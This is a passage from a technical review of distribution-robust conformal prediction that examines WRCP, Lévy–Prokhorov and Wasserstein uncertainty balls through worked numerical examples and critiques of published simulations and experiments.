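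δ = ½ E_P |ŵ(X)/E[ŵ(X)] − w(X)|.

Theorem 2 guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α minus δ times the slope of the worst-case coverage as a function of the level. For a 90% target and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this slope is 1.25 at ρ = 0.01 and 1.8 at ρ = 0.05, so δ = 0.05 lowers the guarantee by about 6 and 9 percentage points, respectively. Ai and Ren expect the estimates to be fairly accurate when there are few inputs but consider estimation difficult when there are many.

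For that case they propose a debiased version, D-WRCP, which adds a second model. This model, m̂(x; t), estimates the probability that the score at input x is at most t. D-WRCP estimates the coverage of a threshold t on the intermediate population by

p̂(t) = Σ ŵ(X_i)·[1{S_i ≤ t} − m̂(X_i; t)] / Σ ŵ(X_i) + the average of m̂(X; t) over the test inputs,

where the sums run over the calibration examples and 1{S_i ≤ t} is 1 if the score is at most t and 0 otherwise. The threshold is the smallest t from which p̂ stays at or above the inflated level.

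The average over the test inputs is the second model's prediction of coverage, and the weighted sum corrects it with the calibration scores. If m̂ is exact, the differences in brackets average to zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are exact, any error in m̂ enters both terms with opposite signs and cancels. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust. When neither model is exact, the remaining error is at most the product of the two errors, so a weight error of 0.2 and an error of 0.05 in m̂ leave an error of at most 0.01.

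The finite-sample guarantee is much weaker than this suggests. In Theorem 3, the slope multiplies twice the product error plus

√(16·w_max²/n + 2/m),

where n is the number of calibration examples, m the number of test inputs, and w_max the largest estimated weight relative to the average. Take n = m = 1000, ρ = 0.01, a 90% target and no product error at all. If the inputs have not shifted, so that w_max can be 1, the theorem guarantees 73% coverage. If w_max is 5, it guarantees 11%. The theorem is useful for showing that the error shrinks as the data grow, but it cannot vouch for coverage at these sample sizes.

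It also needs w_max to be finite, and the true weights in the Gaussian example have no upper limit. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, study the effect of capping large weights. They assume that the unknown ratio, or a good approximation to it, belongs to a given class of functions. They aim for calibration-conditional coverage and also bound how far it can exceed the target, since a method that returns every label would otherwise qualify. They assume that the distribution of labels given the inputs does not shift.

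### Simulations

Ai and Ren's main simulation has 50 Gaussian inputs, ten of which affect the label through a linear model with standard normal noise. They fitted the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and used its absolute error as the score. Each of the 100 runs had 2000 training examples, half of them for calibration, and 2000 test examples. In the test population, the mean of one input is higher by η and the mean of another is lower by η, where η is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.8. The KL divergence between the training and test inputs is therefore η² nats, or 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64.

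The labels shift as well. Deviations from the regression line of 1.86 or more become 1.59 times as common, and smaller ones 0.96 times as common. This is a shift of 0.01 nats, and it is the worst shift of that size for a 90% target. The inflated level for ρ = 0.01 is 0.937, and 93.7% of the calibration deviations are smaller than 1.86. With a perfect regression, an ordinary 90% interval extends 1.645 to either side, and its coverage drops to 86.4% under this shift. The robust interval extends 1.86 to either side, which makes it 13% longer, and covers exactly 90%.

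The estimated versions came close to this. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both fell short of 90% coverage, while WRCP and D-WRCP had almost exactly 90% at ρ = 0.01 and stayed near it for radii between 0.005 and 0.025. This was expected because these radii would give between 89.0% and 92.7% with a perfect regression. The joint ball's coverage was far too high, and it often returned infinite intervals, which Ai and Ren plotted with a length of 17, compared with 3.7 for the ideal robust interval.

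However, the comparison puts the joint ball at a disadvantage. Ai and Ren set its radius to ρ plus the estimated divergence between the two input distributions, as a user who makes no assumption about the scores would have to do. But in this simulation the lasso's errors barely depend on the inputs, so the scores shift by only about 0.01 nats. A joint ball of radius 0.01, which needs no weights, should have done about as well as WRCP, but Ai and Ren did not run it. In another simulation, where only the labels shifted, the joint ball was again too cautious, which they attribute to error in estimating the input shift, which was zero.

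When only the inputs shifted, weighted conformal prediction reached its target and WRCP covered slightly too much, as expected, since it protects against a shift that did not occur. Linear and nonlinear models gave the same pattern of results. Ai and Ren report that the choice of divergence had only a mild effect, but the same radius allows a different amount of shift under each divergence. The label shift in the main simulation measures 0.01 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, 0.023 in chi-square and 0.037 in total variation, and a radius of 0.01 gives levels of 0.937, 0.926 and 0.910 respectively.

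### Real data

The paper has four applications, all with an 80% target, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and 100 random splits.

The census application is the clearest example of a natural shift. Ai and Ren predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, calibrating on New York and testing on South Dakota, with nine features that become 76 after coding the categories. Each run used 2000 people from each state. Both the populations and the relation between features and income differ between the states. Another application uses a study of whether a prompt to think about accuracy changes people's willingness to share COVID-19 headlines. The training and calibration data came from the original study, which had 811 usable participants, and the test data came from a replication with 1583 participants. The replication had found a much smaller effect of the prompt.

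The third dataset is partly synthetic. It comes from a study of 10,391 students, of whom 3,384 received an intervention meant to instil a growth mindset. The task was to predict how the other students would have done with the intervention. Nobody can observe this, so Ai and Ren simulated the outcomes. They then removed two of the features that influence the outcomes, so the distribution of labels given the remaining features differs between the groups.

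On all three datasets, coverage stayed below 80% with ordinary and weighted conformal prediction and rose well above 80% with the joint ball. WRCP and D-WRCP came close to 80% with much smaller sets than the joint ball. Weighting alone improved coverage on the census data and slightly on the headline data, so part of the coverage loss on those two datasets came from the inputs. The results are plotted as curves without tabulated values, so the exact differences are hard to state. In the headline study, the joint ball again gave some infinite intervals, which Ai and Ren plotted with a length of 2.

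They describe the range of radii that work as wide. The census and headline experiments used ρ from 0.005 to 0.04, but this eightfold increase raises the level only from 0.838 to 0.896. At any of these radii, WRCP is the same as weighted conformal prediction with a nominal target of 84% to 90%. The experiments show that a moderate increase in the target was enough for these shifts, but they don't show how a user would have known which increase to choose.

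The fourth application, in an appendix, predicts the wealth of regions from satellite images, with 500 images for training and calibration and 200 for testing. The radii run from 0.1 to 0.18, which corresponds to levels from 0.935 to 0.961. WRCP's coverage was again close to 80%, while that of ordinary and weighted conformal prediction fell well short. Weights are hardest to estimate for inputs like these, and Ai and Ren compressed the images with a neural network before training the classifier. They designed D-WRCP for this kind of problem but report no D-WRCP results in the appendix.

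### Bounding the ratio on average or everywhere

A bound on an f-divergence limits how far the likelihood ratio dQ_{Y|X}/dP_{Y|X} strays from 1 on average over the labels, so the ratio can still be very large for labels that are rare enough. One can instead require the ratio to lie between 1/Γ and Γ for every label, for some constant Γ ≥ 1. *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* (Jin, Ren and Candès, 2021) builds robust prediction sets on a condition of this kind. It assumes that an unobserved factor can change a person's odds of treatment by at most a factor of Γ.

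The inflated level is easy to find under the pointwise bound. Misses can become at most Γ times as common, so for a 90% target the threshold may miss 0.1/Γ of the calibration distribution. The two bounds compare as follows for a few shifts in the labels given the inputs:

| Shift in the labels | Γ needed | Level from Γ | Kullback–Leibler radius needed | Level from the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
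| Ai and Ren's simulation | 1.59 | 0.937 | 0.010 | 0.937 |
| Gaussian labels, mean moves by 0.1 standard deviations | infinite | 1 (every label) | 0.005 | 0.927 |
| A kind of label goes from 0.1% to 2% of cases | 20 | 0.995 | 0.041 | 0.964 |
| Any shift with a ratio between ½ and 2 | 2 | 0.950 | 0.231 | 0.996 |

Ai and Ren prefer the average bound because the pointwise one can be too cautious. In the Gaussian row, a tiny shift in the mean makes extreme labels many times more likely, so no finite Γ holds, although coverage hardly changes. *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (Jin, Ren and Zhou, 2022) gives a stylised example of the same problem, in which assuming a pointwise bound gives no informative range for a treatment effect. The paper develops the average version for this reason, and WRCP applies directly to its model.

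In the last row, however, the bound on the ratios needs the lower level. If a user has good reason to believe that no label becomes more than twice or less than half as common, a level of 0.95 is enough. The smallest ball that contains all such shifts needs a level of 0.996, because it also contains much more harmful shifts, with much larger ratios on rare labels. Which bound gives smaller sets therefore depends on what the user knows about the shift.

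### The bound at almost every input

WRCP averages over labels but not over inputs, so the label distribution must stay within ρ of its calibration counterpart at almost every x. The radius ρ must therefore cover the largest label shift, even if it occurs at only a few inputs. If the labels shift by 0.5 nats for a tenth of the test inputs and not at all for the rest, ρ has to be 0.5, which again gives the level of 0.99974 from the Gaussian example.

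This also matters for estimating ρ. Theorem 4 allows an estimate ρ̂ from independent data, and the guarantee holds if ρ̂ is at least as large as the divergence at every input, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. Ai and Ren suggest estimating ρ from a small labelled sample of the test population, but that sample may contain no examples from the inputs where the labels changed most. If the estimate is too low, a weaker guarantee still holds. For example, with ρ̂ = 0.01, a true value of 0.05 and exact weights, coverage is guaranteed to be at least 84.7% for a 90% target.

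The condition looks stronger than necessary. The f-divergence between the test population and the intermediate population, which has test inputs and calibration labels, is exactly the average of D_f(Q_{Y|X=x}‖P_{Y|X=x}) over the test inputs. The data-processing inequality applies to these two populations as a whole, so a bound on the average should suffice for marginal coverage. Ai and Ren's lemma that worst-case coverage is jointly convex in the radius and the level also supports this, because it allows averaging over both, but they do not draw this conclusion in the paper. In the example, the average is 0.05 nats and the level drops back to 0.969.

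A bound on the average divergence still allows coverage to drop from 96.9% to 68% in the tenth of inputs where the labels shifted by 0.5 nats, while overall coverage stays above 90%. A bound at every input would not guarantee 90% coverage within that group either, since Theorem 1 concerns marginal coverage in both cases. It helps the group only by raising the threshold.

No later paper seems to have restated WRCP with the averaged condition. The closest is *Robust Conditional Conformal Prediction via Branched Normalizing Flow* (2026), which studies coverage at individual inputs when the joint distribution shifts. It measures the gap between actual and target coverage at each input and averages it over the test inputs, because the gap at a single input does not reflect how often that input occurs.

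## Lévy–Prokhorov balls and the wildlife-camera test

Suppose a camera's lens goes slightly out of focus after deployment, blurring every photograph a little. The pictures look almost the same as before, but their exact pixel values are different. If none of the blurred pictures can occur under the calibration distribution, the Kullback–Leibler and chi-square divergences are infinite. Total variation is 1, its largest value, so a total-variation ball needs radius 1 to include the blurred pictures' distribution, and a ball that large contains every distribution. This happens because an f-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same picture and does not account for how similar different pictures are.

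The scores of sharp and blurred pictures can still overlap, so an f-divergence ball around the score distribution may well contain the distribution of blurred-picture scores. But the user can know how strong the blur is without knowing what radius to choose.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance that accounts for how similar examples are. Its method adds a fixed amount to the threshold to protect against small changes in every example, and raises the quantile level to protect against large changes in a few.

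### Small changes everywhere, large changes in a few places

Imagine moving the calibration examples to new positions until they follow the test distribution. There are many ways to do this, and the Lévy–Prokhorov distance is the smallest fraction of the probability that has to travel farther than ε:

LP_ε(P, Q) = min over γ of γ(‖z₁ − z₂‖ > ε).

Here z is an input together with its label, and γ ranges over all joint distributions of pairs (z₁, z₂) in which z₁ follows the calibration distribution P and z₂ follows the test distribution Q. The ball with radius (ε, ρ) contains every Q for which LP_ε(P, Q) is at most ρ. The classical Lévy–Prokhorov metric uses one number for both the distance ε and the fraction ρ. With two numbers, a user can allow for noise in every image but only a few wrong labels.

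Aolaritei and colleagues prove that every test distribution in the ball arises from P in two steps. First, every example may move by up to ε. Then up to a fraction ρ of the probability may move anywhere. For a given Q, the two steps come from the way of moving P to Q that moves the least probability farther than ε. The first step makes the moves of at most ε, and the second makes the longer ones, which involve at most a fraction ρ of the probability. Conversely, any distribution produced by these two steps is in the ball, because only examples moved in the second step can end up more than ε from where they started. Both steps can depend on the example, so the worst shift in the ball can be concentrated on the examples whose movement reduces coverage most.

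With ε = 0, only the second step remains, and the ball is the total-variation ball of radius ρ. With ρ = 0, only the first step remains, and the ball is one in ∞-Wasserstein distance. This distance is the smallest d for which one distribution can be turned into the other without moving any example farther than d. An ordinary Wasserstein ball limits the average distance moved instead.

### From images to scores

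As with f-divergences, the method needs only the distribution of the scores. A score is k-Lipschitz if moving an example by a distance d changes its score by at most kd. Suppose a shift moves all but a fraction ρ of the examples by at most ε. The scores of those examples then change by at most kε. The remaining examples can get any score, but they make up at most a fraction ρ, so the score distribution stays within a Lévy–Prokhorov ball of radius (kε, ρ).

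For house prices with the absolute-error score |y − μ(x)|, changing the price by a dollar changes the score by at most a dollar. If sale prices in a new district include a fee of up to $2,500 that was absent from the calibration data, the fee changes each score by at most $2,500, whatever the model. For changes in the inputs, k depends on how steeply the model's output can change, which is hard to bound tightly for a large neural network.

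Aolaritei and colleagues remark that a continuous score on a compact range of data is Lipschitz. This is not always true. For example, the square root is continuous between 0 and 1 but infinitely steep at 0. Standard neural networks do satisfy the condition on bounded inputs, though the Lipschitz constant may be huge.

Moving to scores can also make the method more conservative, which did not happen with unrestricted f-divergence balls. The constant k is set by the steepest part of the score function, but most images may lie where the function is nearly flat. The ball of scores then contains shifts that no change of size ε in the data could cause. From here on, ε is measured in score units and includes the factor k.

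### The worst-case coverage and quantile

Let F(q) be the share of calibration scores at or below q, and suppose the threshold is q. A share F(q − ε) of the scores lies at least ε below the threshold, so small moves can't lift these scores above it. Large moves can lift at most a fraction ρ. Coverage under any shift in the ball is therefore at least

F(q − ε) − ρ,

or zero if this is negative. No better bound is possible. If every score rises by ε and a further fraction ρ of the probability moves from covered scores to scores above the threshold, coverage is exactly this low.

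To keep coverage at 1 − α, the threshold must satisfy F(q − ε) ≥ 1 − α + ρ. The smallest threshold that does so is the worst-case quantile:

Quantile(1 − α + ρ) + ε.

For a regression model with the absolute-error score, ε extends the interval by ε at each end. Its effect on a classifier's sets depends on the score. Aolaritei and colleagues use the negative log-probability of a label in their experiments, so adding ε to the threshold divides the minimum probability for including a class by e^ε. With a threshold of 3, the minimum is about 5%, so a set can contain at most 20 classes. Adding ε = 2 lowers the minimum to about 0.67%, so a set can contain up to 148.

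The formula requires ρ to be smaller than α. If a shift can move more than a fraction α of the scores anywhere, it can make the (1 − α)-quantile arbitrarily large, and only the trivial set keeps its coverage. A remark in the paper instead gives the worst-case quantile for ρ ≥ α as the largest calibration score, although the argument after it constructs shifts with arbitrarily large quantiles. Someone who followed the remark with α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2 would get a finite threshold whose coverage could fall to 80%. When ρ = α, the worst-case quantile is the largest score possible under the calibration distribution, plus ε. We cannot determine that maximum from a finite sample, so in practice the trivial set is already necessary. The rest of the paper assumes that ρ is smaller than α.

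### The threshold for 1000 calibration examples

Suppose the threshold is q = s + ε, where s is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores. The coverage bound F(q − ε) − ρ then equals F(s) − ρ. Averaged over calibration sets, F(s) is at least k/(n+1), so marginal coverage is at least k/(n+1) − ρ.

With n = 1000, α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the 950th smallest score gives 89.9%, just short of the target. To correct this, Aolaritei and colleagues replace α in the formula by

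β = α + (α − ρ − 2)/n,

which is 0.09805 here. The level becomes 1 − β + ρ = 0.95195, so the threshold is the 952nd smallest score plus ε. Their correction is slightly too cautious, since the 951st score already gives 951/1001 − 0.05, or just over 90%. That is the score that ordinary split conformal prediction would use for a 95% target. The whole method thus amounts to raising the nominal target from 1 − α to 1 − α + ρ and adding ε to the threshold.

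The number of calibration examples needed for a finite threshold depends on α − ρ but not on ε. At α = 0.1, the simpler rule needs 19 examples for ρ = 0.05 and 99 for ρ = 0.09. The published correction needs about twice as many.

### Shifts that suit this ball and shifts that do not

When every score rises by a little, a Lévy–Prokhorov ball can be much less costly than an f-divergence ball, even if the divergence is finite. Suppose a model's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so that a 90% interval extends 1.645σ to either side of the prediction. A shift then increases every absolute error by 0.1σ. The smallest balls around the score distribution that contain this shift lead to the following intervals when the calibration set is large:

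| Ball | Radius needed | Quantile level | Interval extends to either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lévy–Prokhorov | ε = 0.1σ, ρ = 0 | 0.900 | 1.745σ, including ε |
| Chi-square | 0.091 | 0.959 | 2.05σ |
| Total variation | 0.080 | 0.980 | 2.32σ |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.085 | 0.980 | 2.33σ |

The Lévy–Prokhorov interval is 6% longer than the ordinary one and has exactly 90% coverage after the shift. The other intervals are 24% to 42% longer because their balls also contain shifts that lower coverage much more.

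The chi-square ball does better than the Lévy–Prokhorov ball when the mix of examples changes. In the earlier example, group B grew from 10% to 20% of the population, and every score in B was larger than every score in A. Unless ε is large enough to span the gap between the groups' scores, a Lévy–Prokhorov ball needs ρ = 0.1 to contain this shift, because a tenth of the probability has to move from A to B. At a 90% target, that gives the trivial set. A chi-square ball of radius 0.111 contains the same shift and needs only the 0.963 level. This is because it contains only distributions that reweight the calibration scores, while the Lévy–Prokhorov ball also contains distributions in which the displaced tenth takes any score at all.

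Aolaritei and colleagues emphasise that their ball contains distributions that put probability where the calibration distribution has none, and they say f-divergence balls cannot contain such distributions. This is true for Kullback–Leibler and chi-square but not for total variation, which is also an f-divergence. However, total variation does not treat moving probability a short distance as less serious than moving it a long one.

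### Noisy pixels and wrong labels

Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and ImageNet with artificial shifts designed to match the two parts of the ball. For the small changes, they normalised the test images by their mean and standard deviation, then added random noise between −u and u to every pixel. For the large changes, they replaced a random fraction p of the test labels with a neighbouring label. They did not alter the calibration data. They used three settings, (p, u) = (0.01, 0.25), (0.025, 0.5) and (0.05, 1.0), with 30 random splits into calibration and test data and a target coverage of 90%.

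They set ρ = p and ε = 2u, and compared the resulting sets with standard conformal sets and with the chi-square sets of Cauchois and colleagues. The standard sets lost more coverage as the noise and the number of wrong labels increased, while both robust methods reached the target coverage in every setting. The Lévy–Prokhorov sets were about as large as the chi-square sets on ImageNet and much smaller on MNIST. They plotted the results but did not tabulate coverage or set sizes.

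The choice ρ = p follows from the theory, since a wrong label can change a score by any amount but affects only a fraction p of the examples. It is also close to the value needed in the experiment. If prediction sets never contained a wrong label, mislabeling 5% of the examples would lower the coverage of a 90% set to 85.5%. A 95% set would have 90.25% coverage, almost exactly the 90% target.

In this experiment, however, a set counts as correct only if it contains the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. A user who wants the set to contain the digit shown in the image does not benefit from sets enlarged to include recording errors. The test is more relevant to cases where labels really change, such as when a new group of experts classifies borderline cases differently.

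The choice ε = 2u is harder to justify. Aolaritei and colleagues found that estimating the score's Lipschitz constant from data gives a rather loose bound. They chose k = 2, which is not a proven bound, because it gave valid coverage over the whole range of noise levels. Setting ε = 2u also treats the noise as a move of length u, which is correct only if the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel. In Euclidean distance, the same noise can move a 784-pixel MNIST image by up to 28u, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet models, by up to 388u.

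A constant of 2 is also implausible if distance means the largest change in one pixel. It would mean that no change of up to 0.25 per pixel, even a targeted one, could alter the probability of any label by more than a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Yet according to the paper's introduction, small, targeted changes to an image can drastically alter a classifier's predictions. The experiment therefore shows that ε = 2u is enough for random noise on these two datasets, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is enough for other noise of the same size.

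The condition can be weaker than a true Lipschitz bound. The guarantee still holds if the scores of a few images rise by more than 2u, as long as ρ is large enough to cover both those images and the wrong labels. With ρ = p, the wrong labels alone may use up all of ρ.

Another way to get a valid Lipschitz constant is to design the network so that its constant is bounded. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* does this to compute robust sets for adversarial attacks, where someone deliberately chooses the most harmful small change. According to its abstract, earlier methods for large problems gave sets that were too large or required too much computation. With this approach, the user can no longer keep an existing model and change only the threshold.

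### The comparison with chi-square sets

Aolaritei and colleagues tuned the chi-square radius by hand for each combination of p and u, looking for one just large enough to reach the target coverage. They used neither of Cauchois and colleagues' procedures for estimating the radius, because they considered the procedures computationally complex and their assumptions restrictive. They report that coverage was so sensitive to the radius that it was hard to find a value that gave tight sets.

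The choice of radius explains the larger chi-square sets on MNIST better than any weakness of the ball itself, because thresholds and chi-square radii are interchangeable up to the largest calibration score.

That choice is especially difficult on MNIST. A good classifier gives nearly every digit a probability close to 1, so most scores are close to zero and only a few are large. Adding ε moves the threshold directly into the sparse upper range, whereas the chi-square method reaches it only by using a very high quantile level. For a 90% target, the 0.998 level corresponds to a radius of 4.8 and the 0.999 level to 9.8. With 1000 calibration examples, these two levels pick out adjacent scores, and the largest scores change a lot from one calibration set to the next. Consistent with this, Aolaritei and colleagues found that set sizes varied most where the sets were large, particularly with the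 chi-square method.

The constant k = 2 worked in all three settings on both datasets, an advantage over a radius that needs tuning each time. But k was itself chosen by looking at test coverage, so the results don't show how either method would have performed without test labels.

A user who knows p and u could also add the same noise to the calibration images, corrupt the same fraction of their labels, and run ordinary split conformal prediction on the result. This simpler method would give the target coverage for this shift without a Lipschitz constant or a ball. A robust set is useful when the user knows only a limit on the noise and not its distribution, but the experiment does not include such a case.

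### The wildlife cameras

The third dataset, iWildCam, has a natural shift. It consists of pictures from camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically. The task is to assign each picture to one of 182 classes. Pictures from new locations differ in lighting, colour, camera angle, background and vegetation, and the animals appear in different proportions.

Aolaritei and colleagues used a ResNet-50 that the dataset's creators had trained. They calibrated on pictures from the same locations as the training data but from different dates, and tested on the dataset's separate test set of shifted pictures. They measured coverage and average set size for values of ε from 0 to 2 and of ρ from 0 to 0.02.

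Standard conformal prediction (ε = ρ = 0) fell short of the 90% coverage target. Coverage rose with either parameter, and the pairs that gave exactly 90% formed a curve along which a larger ε compensated for a smaller ρ. The prediction sets on this curve contained roughly 7 of the 182 classes. Increasing either parameter beyond this curve made the sets unnecessarily large.

Seven classes out of 182 is a usefully small set for a difficult shift, but its size measures how well the classifier performs on the new pictures, and we learn little from it about the Lévy–Prokhorov ball. With a fixed model and test set, coverage depends only on the threshold, so all pairs on the curve give practically the same threshold, which is the 90% quantile of the scores from the shifted pictures. Ordinary split conformal prediction calibrated on labelled pictures from that test set would have found this threshold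 too, and so would a chi-square ball with the right radius.

A pair on the curve also might not describe the shift. The true shift lies in the ball only if almost all of the new scores are within ε of the old ones, over the whole range of scores. Reaching 90% coverage tests this at only one threshold, and the same pair might fail at a 95% target. Aolaritei and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the results suggest these balls can capture real shifts even when nobody knows in advance how to divide the shift into small and large changes.

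That division also loses its physical meaning here. A different background changes most pixels by a large amount, even if it hardly changes the score. A change in the proportions of the animals is the kind of shift this ball handles worst. In this experiment, ε is only an amount added to the threshold and has no link to the cameras.

### Choosing ε and ρ without test labels

Aolaritei and colleagues say that estimating ε and ρ automatically would be a useful next step for cases like iWildCam. Later work has adopted the Lévy–Prokhorov ball but gives no general way to set the two parameters. *When Environments Shift* uses the same worst-case quantile in robot planning. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* derives a calibration-conditional guarantee for the same ball and, for each type of image corruption, maps the prediction set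 size over a grid of parameter values.

On that grid, sets grow steeply with the local parameter ε and more gently with ρ as long as ε is small. The paper marks ε = 0.002 and ρ = 0.020 as a good choice. For fog, the smallest values on the grid were enough. The score in these experiments is at most 1, and a threshold above 1 admits every class, so an ε that is sensible for one score can be far too large for another. For example, if the score is one minus the probability of a class, a threshold of 0.99 admits classes with a probability of at least 1%, and raising it by 0.01 admits all classes.

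*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) avoids choosing a ball. It deals with the loss of coverage by using unlabelled test data and optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution to another as efficiently as possible. It still needs assumptions about any change in how the labels depend on the inputs.

The Lévy–Prokhorov parameters are easier to estimate than an f-divergence if labelled test data are available. Coverage holds if the share of test scores at or below q is at least F(q − ε) − ρ for every q. With ε fixed, the required ρ is the largest amount by which F(q − ε) exceeds that share, and samples from the two distributions can bound it from above. With 2000 scores from each, the estimate of this gap is too low by more than about 0.06 in at most 5% of cases.

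In the earlier coin-toss example, the chi-square divergence was 1 although coverage hardly changed. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance in that example is practically zero once ε exceeds the width of a typical pair of intervals.

But an error of 0.06 is large when ρ has to stay below 0.1, and a user with 2000 labelled test examples can calibrate on them directly. A user who has labelled pictures from earlier camera locations, as with the nine hospitals, needs only the threshold that each location required, not ε and ρ.

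The two parameters are most useful when the user can determine both without test scores. In the house-price example, the new fee gives ε = $2,500. Suppose an audit also shows that at most 2% of the new listings have a mistyped floor area, which can throw the prediction off by any amount. With 1000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the threshold is then the 921st smallest score plus $2,500.

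## Wasserstein balls

To use a Lévy–Prokhorov ball, a user needs to know how far most examples may move and what fraction may move farther, but often the user knows only the average distance. For example, a spot check in a new district may show that recorded floor areas are off by two square metres on average, without showing whether every listing is slightly wrong or a few are badly wrong.

The 1-Wasserstein distance measures a shift by such an average. It is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn the calibration distribution P into the test distribution Q:

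W(P, Q) = min over γ of the average of ‖z₁ − z₂‖.

Here γ ranges over the same joint distributions as in the Lévy–Prokhorov distance. The ball of radius r contains every Q with W(P, Q) ≤ r. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2018) describes the radius as a budget for transport costs.

The step from data to scores works as it did for Lévy–Prokhorov balls. If the score is k-Lipschitz, a shift of size r in the data moves the score distribution by at most kr. For example, if the house-price model adds $3,000 per square metre, floor areas that are off by two square metres on average change the scores by at most $6,000 on average. From here on, r is in score units.

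### The cheapest way to lower coverage

A shift lowers coverage only by moving scores from below the threshold t to above it, and moving them any farther wastes budget. The most harmful shift therefore moves scores from just below t to just above it, starting with the closest.

Coverage falls below 1 − α only if more than a fraction α of the scores ends up above t. The cheapest candidates are the largest scores. Those already above t cost nothing, and each of the others costs its distance to t. The threshold is safe if moving the whole top fraction α uses up the budget:

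∫ max(t − Quantile(u), 0) du ≥ r, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

The worst-case quantile is the smallest t that satisfies this condition.

For scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1 and α = 0.1, the ordinary threshold is 0.9. If t = 0.9 + d and d is at most 0.1, the scores between 0.9 and t make up a fraction d and have to travel d/2 on average, which costs d²/2. Setting this equal to r gives

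t = 0.9 + √(2r), up to r = 0.005.

At r = 0.005, t reaches 1, the largest calibration score. Beyond that, the whole top tenth has to travel. Its mean is 0.95, so the cost is 0.1·(t − 0.95), and

t = 0.95 + 10r, for r above 0.005.

Even a small radius can raise the threshold substantially. An average movement of 0.0001 raises it by 0.014, or 141 times as much, because the shift can concentrate all the movement on the few scores just below the threshold. More generally, if the scores have density f near the ordinary threshold, a small radius r adds about √(2r/f) to it.

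### The mean of the worst scores

Once the threshold exceeds every score, the same calculation shows that the worst-case quantile of any distribution is r/α plus the mean of the largest fraction α of the scores. Only these scores move, so an average movement of r over all scores means an average of r/α over these. For a smaller radius, the formula still gives a safe threshold, but a higher one than necessary. At r = 0.001 in the uniform example, it gives 0.960 instead of 0.945.

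The formula comes from work on chance constraints, which require a decision to be safe with at least a given probability. Chen and colleagues study chance constraints that must hold for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around a finite sample. They prove that a decision is acceptable exactly when moving the allowed fraction of the data points into the unsafe region would shift the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at least the radius. This is the condition above when the decision is a threshold and the unsafe region is all larger scores. *On Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Programs with Wasserstein Distance* (2018) rewrites the constraint in terms of conditional value-at-risk, the mean of the worst outcomes, and the formula follows by algebra.

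The result for finite samples is easy to apply by hand. Suppose the two largest of ten errors are $40,000 and $30,000 and the target is 80%. For r = $500, the threshold is $35,000, because raising the second-largest error by $5,000 moves the distribution a tenth of that distance, or $500. For r = $2,000, the threshold is $45,000, the mean of the two largest errors plus $2,000/0.2.

Conditional value-at-risk is a popular approximation to the exact condition. *On Approximations of Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (Chen et al., 2022) characterises it as a tight convex approximation, which matters when the decision has many components and the exact problem is hard to solve. But the paper also shows that the approximation can lead to much worse decisions. Conformal prediction doesn't need it because finding a single threshold is easy.

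These thresholds guarantee coverage for distributions in a ball around the empirical distribution of the ten errors. Covering a ball around the distribution that produced the errors requires a margin for sampling error. With 1000 calibration examples, there is at least a 95% chance that, for every value, the share of calibration scores at or below it exceeds the true probability by no more than 0.039. Repeating the calculation with α = 0.1 − 0.039 = 0.061 therefore gives 90% coverage throughout the ball with 95% confidence. In the uniform example with r = 0.005, this raises the threshold from 1.00 to about 1.05.

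### From an average to a Lévy–Prokhorov ball

By Markov's inequality, if examples move by r on average, at most a fraction r/ε of them can move farther than ε. A Wasserstein ball of radius r is therefore contained in the Lévy–Prokhorov ball with parameters (ε, r/ε) for any ε > 0, so a threshold that guarantees coverage over the Lévy–Prokhorov ball also guarantees it over the Wasserstein ball.

Using the larger Lévy–Prokhorov ball in place of the Wasserstein ball makes the threshold higher than necessary. In the uniform example with r = 0.005, the best ε is 0.071, the displaced fraction is also 0.071, and the threshold is 1.04 instead of 1.00. The Lévy–Prokhorov ball allows every score to rise by 0.071, which alone is about fourteen times the allowed Wasserstein distance, and it also allows 7% of the scores to move anywhere. The table gives the thresholds for several radii.

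| Radius r | Worst-case quantile | Mean of the worst tenth plus 10r | Best Lévy–Prokhorov ball containing the Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.914 | 0.951 | 0.920 |
| 0.001 | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.963 |
| 0.005 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.041 |
| 0.01 | 1.050 | 1.050 | 1.100 |

A user who knows only the average movement should therefore use the Wasserstein threshold directly, but knowing more than the average often helps. If the ordinary threshold for house prices is $40,000 and the errors are normally distributed, an average change of $6,000 raises the threshold to about $110,000. If the user also knew that no listing is off by more than two square metres, the Lévy–Prokhorov threshold would be $46,000.

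The same thing happens with the earlier shift that raised every absolute error by 0.1σ. The smallest Wasserstein ball that contains it has radius 0.1σ and gives an interval that extends 3.06σ to either side. This is wider than the interval from any of the four balls compared in the previous section.

A Wasserstein ball also gives a needlessly large threshold when the mix of examples changes. Suppose group A's scores are uniform between 0 and 0.9 and group B's between 0.9 and 1, and B grows from 10% to 20% of the population. The Wasserstein distance is 0.05, so the threshold is 1.45, although 0.95 would be enough. If the score cannot exceed 1, as with one minus the probability of a class, the prediction set then contains every class. A chi-square ball handles this kind of shift better than a Wasserstein or Lévy–Prokhorov ball.

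### Training a model to shrink the distance

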